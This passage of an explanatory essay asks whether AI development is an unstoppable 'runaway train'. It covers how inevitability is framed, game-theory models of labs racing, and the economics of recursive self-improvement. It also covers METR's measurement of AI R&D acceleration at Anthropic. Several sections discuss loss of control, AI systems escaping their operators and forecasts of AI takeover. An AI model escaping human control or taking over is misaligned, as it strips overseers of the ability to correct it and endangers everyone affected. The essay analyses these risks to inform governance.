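People who accept most of the train image still draw opposite conclusions from it. In 2025 Amodei concluded that people should steer. He thought people could still choose the order in which companies build things, what they use AI for and how they release it. When he repeated some of this argument in January 2026, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused him in *On The Adolescence of Technology* of "narrowing the window of potential actions" while presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes. If steering is treated as the only serious option, anyone who wants to stop looks unserious before the discussion has begun.

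President Trump concludes that the United States should move faster than China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. His conclusion follows only if the winner can control what it has built. If the main danger is that an AI system escapes its operators, the leading country may be the first where that happens.

Others want a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in September 2026 that the situation was "insane and must not be allowed to continue". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quoted him alongside Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tegmark put the chance of losing control within the next few decades "way above 50%", but only if humanity allowed "a completely unfettered race" to build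 billions of superintelligent robots, so his estimate is a warning about one policy rather than an unconditional prediction. Supporters of a ban believe AI development is dangerous and fast, but a ban can work only if that development can still be stopped. They therefore can't accept the strongest version of the runaway-train claim, that nothing can stop it.

Hardly anyone openly recommends giving up. More often, people see that attitude in their opponents. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, see it in some critics of the industry who think AI's harms are so deeply rooted in society that regulation is futile. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety start-up Neolithic and supports a temporary global pause, sees it in people who say China would never agree to a deal. According to Common Dreams, he called giving up on international policy too early "a loser attitude".

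### How researchers have studied this kind of talk

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, March 2026) examines how witnesses described AI to lawmakers at six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach recorded who the witnesses were and found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach also looked for recurring stories about what AI is doing to society, and concluded that the witnesses used these stories to argue for particular kinds of regulation, while dismissing others as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

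This is good evidence of who testified but weaker evidence of their influence, because a transcript can't show whether a senator believed a witness or would have voted differently after hearing someone else. Finding themes in testimony also takes judgement, and Leach is not neutral. The paper's introduction calls the pursuit of general-purpose AI a choice made by powerful people at a few companies. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so much of the testimony may have had little to do with whether anyone can stop AI.

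Leach borrows an idea from Langdon Winner, a political theorist who wrote about a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. The machine favoured large farms and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and many people dismissed its opponents as against technology or progress. Winner argued that society has the most freedom to choose when a technology first arrives, because equipment, investment and habit later fix the early choices in place. Leach uses this argument to show that people do have a choice. But it also partly supports the runaway-train claim, because it means the choice becomes harder with every data centre that companies build.

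In August 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the visions of the future in three manifestos, each chosen to represent a different camp. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, represented people who fear human extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represented those who want to accelerate technological development. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics who care most about present harms such as surveillance and bias. For each text they asked what future it describes, whose interests it favours, what role it gives to technology and how much power it leaves to humans.

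They conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as already decided, which leaves governments with only extreme options. Their own descriptions of the texts don't fully support this. MIRI wants an international effort to halt AI or regulate it strictly, with an "off switch", and DAIR wants communities to be free to reject harmful systems. Both positions assume that people can change what happens. MIRI thinks disaster is close to certain once someone builds a misaligned superintelligence, but that doesn't mean it thinks someone is certain to build one. One text per camp is also a small sample, which the two researchers acknowledge by calling their analysis a snapshot.

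The third study, published in October 2026, has by far the most data. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. They were looking for frames, the ready-made interpretations people use to make sense of something new. They found three main debates: whether AI's abilities come from human design or emerge from sheer scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use it, especially whether to slow its development or speed it up.

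Anthis and colleagues also found that people struggle to decide who is responsible for what AI does to society. "Nobody is driving" is one answer, and it suits anyone who might otherwise be blamed. They warn that people fall back on familiar frames, which makes nuanced positions hard to promote. When the debate is between slowing down and speeding up, for example, it is hard to argue for slowing some kinds of AI and speeding up others. The researchers aimed to build a theory, not to test one. Their data end in 2024, so the study can't show how the events of 2026 changed the debate.

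None of these studies tests whether hearing about a runaway train makes anyone more fatalistic. Some indirect evidence suggests that metaphors affect which policies people support. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research in which people who thought of crime as a virus preferred rehabilitation, while people who thought of it as a beast preferred punishment. Cheng and colleagues also asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like", and found that the answers, such as a brain, a god or a thief, helped predict how much people trusted AI. This correlation doesn't show that the metaphors affect trust, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief.

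### An excuse or a description

People don't usually blame someone who could not have acted otherwise, so an executive who tells the public that nobody can stop AI is also defending his decision to keep building it. Tegmark rejected this defence in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, prepared for a series of meetings US senators held in 2023. He wrote that the creation of uncontrollable AI "is not inevitable" and blamed the race on investors and "perverse profit incentives".

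Talk of inevitability may also be self-fulfilling. An investor who believes AI is inevitable will want to own part of it. The company that takes the money has to build something that justifies the investment, and its spending persuades rivals that they must spend too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach called the result a lock-in, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

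The reply is that the incentives are real and that describing them does not create them. Hinton no longer had a job at Google to protect when he said that nobody could stop it competing with Microsoft, although he added that he thought Google had done nothing wrong. Sanders uses the train image and wants to stop the companies, so it can't be only an industry excuse. Tegmark's statement also partly supports the reply, since he agrees that market incentives drive the race but disagrees that nobody can change them.

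Both sides can be right, as a bank run shows. Customers who expect everyone else to withdraw their money are sensible to withdraw theirs, and by doing so they bring down a bank that might have survived. Their expectation is correct, but it also helps cause the run. Governments made bank runs much rarer by guaranteeing deposits, whereas telling each customer to be braver does little good. If AI development works in a similar way, a company that goes on racing may be describing its situation truthfully, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody can change that situation.

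One way to tell an excuse from a description is to check whether the speaker proposes anything against his own interests. In the interview about the train, Amodei suggested that the government might take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue whenever someone pays to use a model, and acknowledged that this was "not in my economic interest". In June 2026 he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would revive the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings serve its own business. A rule that binds every company would harm Anthropic's business less than stopping alone would, but a chief executive who wanted only an excuse would not need to propose such a rule.

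Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, does less well on this test. He wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" on social media on 22 November 2026, a few days after a mathematician at Anthropic said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof. According to Common Dreams, Wang warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He asked the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only issue is how to build it safely. He also wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Avoiding one, he wrote, would probably require the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path.

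Wang questioned whether such systems have to exist, which is notable for someone in charge of building them. But he began by announcing that superintelligence was on its way, and he did not say that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the post but complained that it gave "no hint of what alternative he has in mind". His own was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Wang's appeal to the "whole industry" has the same weakness as much of the talk about the train, because if everyone is responsible for acting differently, no particular company has to go first.

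### Those who reject the alarm

In an interview on 18 September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, responded to Jacob Coxon's claim that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Scaring people is unnecessary. It is irresponsible," he said, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Huang put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at zero per cent. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, presented this as a zero per cent chance of an AI doomsday, which is a much stronger claim because it has no date.

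A few days later Huang told Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate of a catastrophe was "not grounded on science", and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist said it. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, pointed out that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess" in August. Journalists also disagree about what Hinton was estimating. Scribner describes a 10 to 20 per cent chance of societal collapse, while Common Dreams describes the same chance that AI wipes out humanity. Huang is right that nobody has measured this probability, but a government can't conclude from this that the risk is small.

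Huang also told Klein that the alarmists' track record was "literally horrible". That is an unfair test for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. The record on smaller matters is mixed, since Eric Schmidt's forecast about software flaws came true. Huang also complains that frightening predictions do harm, for example by persuading young people that AI will leave them no jobs and that college is pointless. False alarms do real harm of this kind, and people who give warnings should take it into account.

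Each side questions the other's motives. Huang has suggested that AI leaders who call for a slowdown have ulterior motives, and Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reported that he considers their fears a distraction. But a slowdown could reduce sales at Nvidia, which was worth $5.3 trillion at the time because companies want its chips to build and run AI. Asked why Americans should trust him, Huang told CBS News that Nvidia's success depended on the safe use of its products, though any AI company could say the same.

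Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, rejects the alarm about superintelligence for a different reason. She wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving, and that the danger was "technofascists", meaning the people who control the technology. She and Huang agree that AI will not take over, but he trusts the industry far more than she does.

Huang mainly objects to the claim that the train is heading for disaster. He does not deny that competition drives the industry, and he praises it: "America is about competition." He also disputes that there are no brakes. In his view, existing American laws on product liability and on breaking into computers are enough, and the courts should apply those before anyone writes new ones. That could work for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim is known and can sue. It would work less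 well for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage, because liability law mostly applies after the harm is done, and a company that cannot pay has less to fear from it.

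## Competition and AI that builds AI

Jensen Huang praises competition, but people who compare AI to a runaway train think competition traps the companies. They also fear that AI systems that build better AI systems will add to the momentum. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can help work out when a company has no sensible alternative to racing. Economists have also calculated how strong the feedback loop from AI building AI must be to sustain itself.

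### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to race or pace themselves. If both pace themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they take more risks and still end up level. A laboratory that paces itself while its rival races gets 0. These numbers are invented, and only how they compare matters. The outcome depends on what a laboratory gets by racing while its rival paces itself.

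| Choice | Payoff if the rival paces | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone wins a large prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if the racer shares in any catastrophe | 2 | 1 |

If a laboratory gets 4 for racing alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 if the rival paces itself and 1 beats 0 if the rival races. Both laboratories therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a laboratory that was certain its rival would pace itself would do better by racing.

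If the payoff for racing alone is 2, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each laboratory now does best by doing what its rival does. If the rival paces with probability p, the average payoff is 3p for pacing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Pacing is therefore better when p is above one half.

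The two games need different remedies, though they can look the same from outside, with both laboratories racing and saying they wish they weren't. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 1 for racing alone. In a stag hunt, the laboratories only need good reason to expect each other to pace. Huang would presumably reject both descriptions, because if racing adds no danger and brings better products sooner, two racing laboratories do better than two pacing ones.

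### What changes the game

A bigger prize for racing alone makes pacing harder. If that prize is T instead of 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, pacing is better only when p is above 1/(4 − T). At T = 2.5, a laboratory needs to be about 67 per cent confident that its rival will pace, and at T = 2.9, about 91 per cent. Once T reaches 3, no amount of confidence makes pacing the better choice.

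Shared danger has the opposite effect. Suppose racing alone wins a prize worth 4 but has a probability q of causing a catastrophe that leaves the racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when q is above 25 per cent. Nobody has measured q, so each laboratory acts on its own estimate. A laboratory that puts it at 10 per cent values racing alone at 3.6 and will always race. A rival that puts it at 40 per cent values racing alone at only 2.4 and would rather pace, but it has to race too if it knows the first laboratory will.

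Verification, or checking what a rival is doing, can make a laboratory in a stag hunt more confident that its rival will pace. It can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if the laboratories face the same choice with every new generation of models. If each paces until it catches the other racing, and then races for good, a laboratory that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Pacing is then the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But the threat of racing for good fails if nobody can detect the cheating, or if the winner of one round gains a permanent lead, because then there are no later rounds.

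A laboratory also needs more confidence in each rival when it has more of them. If it has four rivals, thinks each is 80 per cent likely to pace, and treats their decisions as independent, the chance that all four will pace is only about 41 per cent. That is too low to justify pacing if it is worthwhile only when everybody does it.

It is hard to tell which game the real companies are playing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. We would expect this in a stag hunt, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down, so it might say the same thing and keep racing. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critique of Anthropic in Tech Trenches, argues that outsiders cannot confirm the company delayed its next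 model, because they never saw the original date. As long as outsiders cannot confirm any company's slowdown, public promises give rivals little reason to change their estimate of p.

Amodei thinks a company can also improve the payoff for being careful alone. He calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice works and its rivals then copy it. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If recruits and customers rewarded caution enough, the payoff for pacing alone might exceed 1, and a laboratory in the stag hunt would then pace whatever its rival did.

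Mowshowitz accepts that this can happen but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race as well. In the prospectus it gave investors before selling shares, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The effect on recruits is probably real, but it is better at spreading a practice that is easy to adopt than at getting a rival to give up months of progress.

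### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Companies in the two-laboratory game are either careful or not, but here each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

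A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, skill usually decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

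In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

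Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everybody's. Setting µ to 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
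| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity each make disaster more likely in every column here. But extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

More surprisingly, teams in the model are always safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak also knows that its only chance of winning is to cut corners on safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and if the gap is small it lowers its own safety level to stay in front. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on µ and e.

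This can be reconciled with the argument for verification, because the two concern different information. A laboratory deciding whether to pace wants to know how careful its rivals are, while the dangerous information in the model is how capable they are. An inspector could try to report a laboratory's level of care without revealing its capability. That would be difficult in practice, since companies advertise their test scores, and anyone checking whether a company has paused training will learn something about how far it has got.

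The model leaves out a lot, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Teams can't have partial information about each other, and every team dislikes every other equally. There is one race with one winner, whereas real companies release new AI models every few months and can lose customers after an accident. The teams also know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, and no government can fine them. The percentages therefore don't tell us the real chance of disaster. The model is useful because it shows that teams which all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. It also supports some of the paper's practical suggestions, such as merging projects and building trust between teams.

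### The race with China

Politicians usually describe the competition as one between countries. President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown and thinks that whoever wins AI wins altogether. In 2025, House Speaker Mike Johnson cited national security when he defended a plan to stop US states from regulating AI.

Democrats have held this idea too. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips. The following month, the administration restricted sales of such chips to China. As he left office in January 2025, Sullivan warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China came out ahead.

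An ordinary commercial lead would hardly justify this urgency, but the case is much stronger if a small lead can become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and sets out its steps. In this view, AI systems at some point do most of the work of AI research, so the country with the best systems also improves them fastest. Its lead grows, and it uses the lead to develop weapons that no rival can resist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's four authors, campaigns for a treaty banning superintelligence, but the paper relies largely on statements by the doctrine's own supporters.

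The doctrine holds only if self-improvement is powerful enough for the leader to keep extending its lead, the leader can control what it has built, and it can stop its rival from copying the results. Theft and distillation would make the last of these difficult.

The main objection to describing AI competition as a race between the United States and China is that the closest competitors are American companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. An American company that slows down for three months therefore has more to fear from another American company than from a Chinese one. Sullivan himself said in January 2025 that private companies were developing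 this technology outside the government. Congress could bind all the American companies at once, but it has no power over Beijing.

American companies have also been more open about wanting superintelligence. Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim for it, and Meta has set up a laboratory to pursue it. The Chinese government's published plans have a different emphasis. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, not for building a machine that surpasses humans.

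Some Chinese companies are nonetheless pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the tasks people do). Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it the company's primary objective, and DeepSeek's founder has named the same goal. Official plans are also weak evidence about secret programmes, and a government that sees a rival pulling ahead can change its plans. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in a paper's title. Yet Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage last.

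Competition from China limits how far and how long American companies could slow down on their own without losing their lead. If all of them halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, a lead of six to 12 months would disappear in one to two years. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because there would be less to copy. But this limit doesn't explain why American companies have to race each other in the meantime.

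### From feedback to runaway growth

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that this is certain. They point out that even if AI did all the research, progress could still fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

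They prefer to ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. An intelligence explosion is a more extreme idea, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Recursive self-improvement need not lead to either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth, because energy, data, experiments and human decisions can limit growth.

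Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. They ask how much a 1 per cent gain in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further gains, with everything else held fixed. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. If the figure is more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself. At exactly 1 per cent, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and below that it slows down unless someone adds people or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1 per cent.

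AI research might be different because better algorithms produce better models, which can then help find better algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of these two effects, 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If earlier discoveries also make later ones easier, with an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.7, which is still below the 1 needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

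Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the real figure. They calculated that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents became available was 9 per cent. They therefore concluded in September 2026 that AI development had not passed the threshold, though they thought the loop was getting stronger.

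A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. Taking 9 out of 15 as a rough measure, the loop had 0.6 of the strength it needed to reach the threshold. In the simplest version of such a model, one unit of progress from people and chips leads to another 0.6 units from AI, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 units. AI development could then settle at 2.5 times the pace that people and chips would achieve without the loop, and never run away.

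The estimate of 9 per cent depends on engineers' reports of how much faster AI made them, and such reports are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency for the whole training process range from 3.5 times to 10 times. Using the higher figure instead of the lower would nearly double the calculated return on research, a larger proportional change than going from 9 to 15 per cent.

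### What could hold the loop back

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI would bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and that further progress would need exponentially more money and chips. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating, but added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

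The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but also find diminishing returns. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, each unit of progress has cost more research money than the one before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went very quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems in mathematics, and that the same persistence works in AI research. One weakness of this comparison is that a computer can check a proof easily, while testing a new way of training a large model usually requires training one.

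Cunningham and colleagues discuss this kind of obstacle at length. AI might run short of chips for experiments, good data, or people with the judgement to choose which ideas to pursue. It might also improve only part of the process, in which case growth would speed up and then stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI cut the computing needed for one step to almost nothing, the whole process would still need about half as much as before, so efficiency would only roughly double. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's power can become at most twice as efficient.

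Progress could also be narrow. AI might become superb at tasks whose answers software can check, including parts of AI research, without improving nearly as fast at running a business or treating patients. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly disputes the assumption that superintelligence in every field will arrive soon after AI research is automated. Narrow progress would make an acceleration less useful to the public, but not necessarily less dangerous, since software can check whether an exploit works.

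Money creates another feedback loop, which connects self-improvement to competition. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening within companies. This loop is slower than the research loop, and it continues only while customers and investors keep paying.

### Measurements at Anthropic

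The best evidence about self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that the share of its research led by Claude had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Even with that rise, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The two findings are compatible because the share of work that AI leads is different from the overall speed of research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent at their old pace, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied similar reasoning to the amount of code Anthropic produces. If research needed coding and other work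 in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could at most double useful output. A larger increase in code would suggest that researchers had changed how they work or that some of the extra code had little value. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Also in September, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (who led the *International AI Safety Report*) and other researchers warned about where automating AI research could lead. Tentative extrapolations published that month suggested that by mid-2028 AI could take over research projects that last months. Extending the trend assumes that no obstacle will appear for nearly two years. But the warning doesn't depend on the exact date, since safeguards and laws also take years to prepare.

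METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, then made a more detailed measurement. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

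The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, without AI, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before.

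This makes Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration partly out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at released models could still attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos. Including Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR's researchers thought the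 figure could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

Staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

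The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check the conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This reason is commercially convenient for Anthropic, but it is also sensible because rivals would be among the most careful readers. Rivals can learn even from the published conclusion that Anthropic has sped up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of news makes a close competitor less careful.

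### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Its public report in August said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

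On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document about Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November said Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But together they mean that Anthropic has declared a doubling that it expects but has not confirmed by measurement.

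Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in AI alignment, said that progress could soon become very rapid and that AI could take over within six to 12 months. He called for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, shared much of his alarm but thought some people were overreacting, and put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. A measurement with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 can support very different forecasts, because small differences in an accelerating trend grow large within a year or two.

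### Does AI development already propel itself?

AI is now meaningfully speeding up the development of its successors, at least at Anthropic. Human researchers still direct the work, and METR learned that most of the gain comes from AI assisting them, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Companies are also adding people and chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories has grown by a factor of two to three each year, and the total stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Nobody knows how long the acceleration would last if that growth stopped.

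A doubling does not establish that an acceleration is self-sustaining. In the simplest model, a loop with only half the necessary strength would eventually double the pace and then leave it there. A loop strong enough to sustain itself would also double the pace before raising it further, so METR's estimate is consistent with both. Its researchers found no major obstacle to faster progress over the next 12 months, but they were not confident about this and changed their minds about the obstacles several times during the study. A better test would be whether each new point on the index makes research more productive than the last one did, after accounting for growth in staff and chips. Companies have the data for this test but publish little of it.

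Self-improvement could change the competition between laboratories long before it became self-sustaining. A company that expects a short lead to become permanent will see more to gain from racing alone, and fewer later rounds in which a rival could punish it for cheating. Both changes move the competition towards a prisoner's dilemma. If the company also doubts that it could control what it built, it will see more danger to itself as well as to others, which moves the competition back towards a stag hunt.

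## Whether developers can slow down

A laboratory can stop its own training runs even if it feels trapped in a race. So the claim that the train has no brakes must mean either that no laboratory will stop for long or that stopping achieves nothing because its rivals carry on. In 2023 the companies ignored a famous request to stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work, and those halts are a better test of the claim.

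### The 2023 letter

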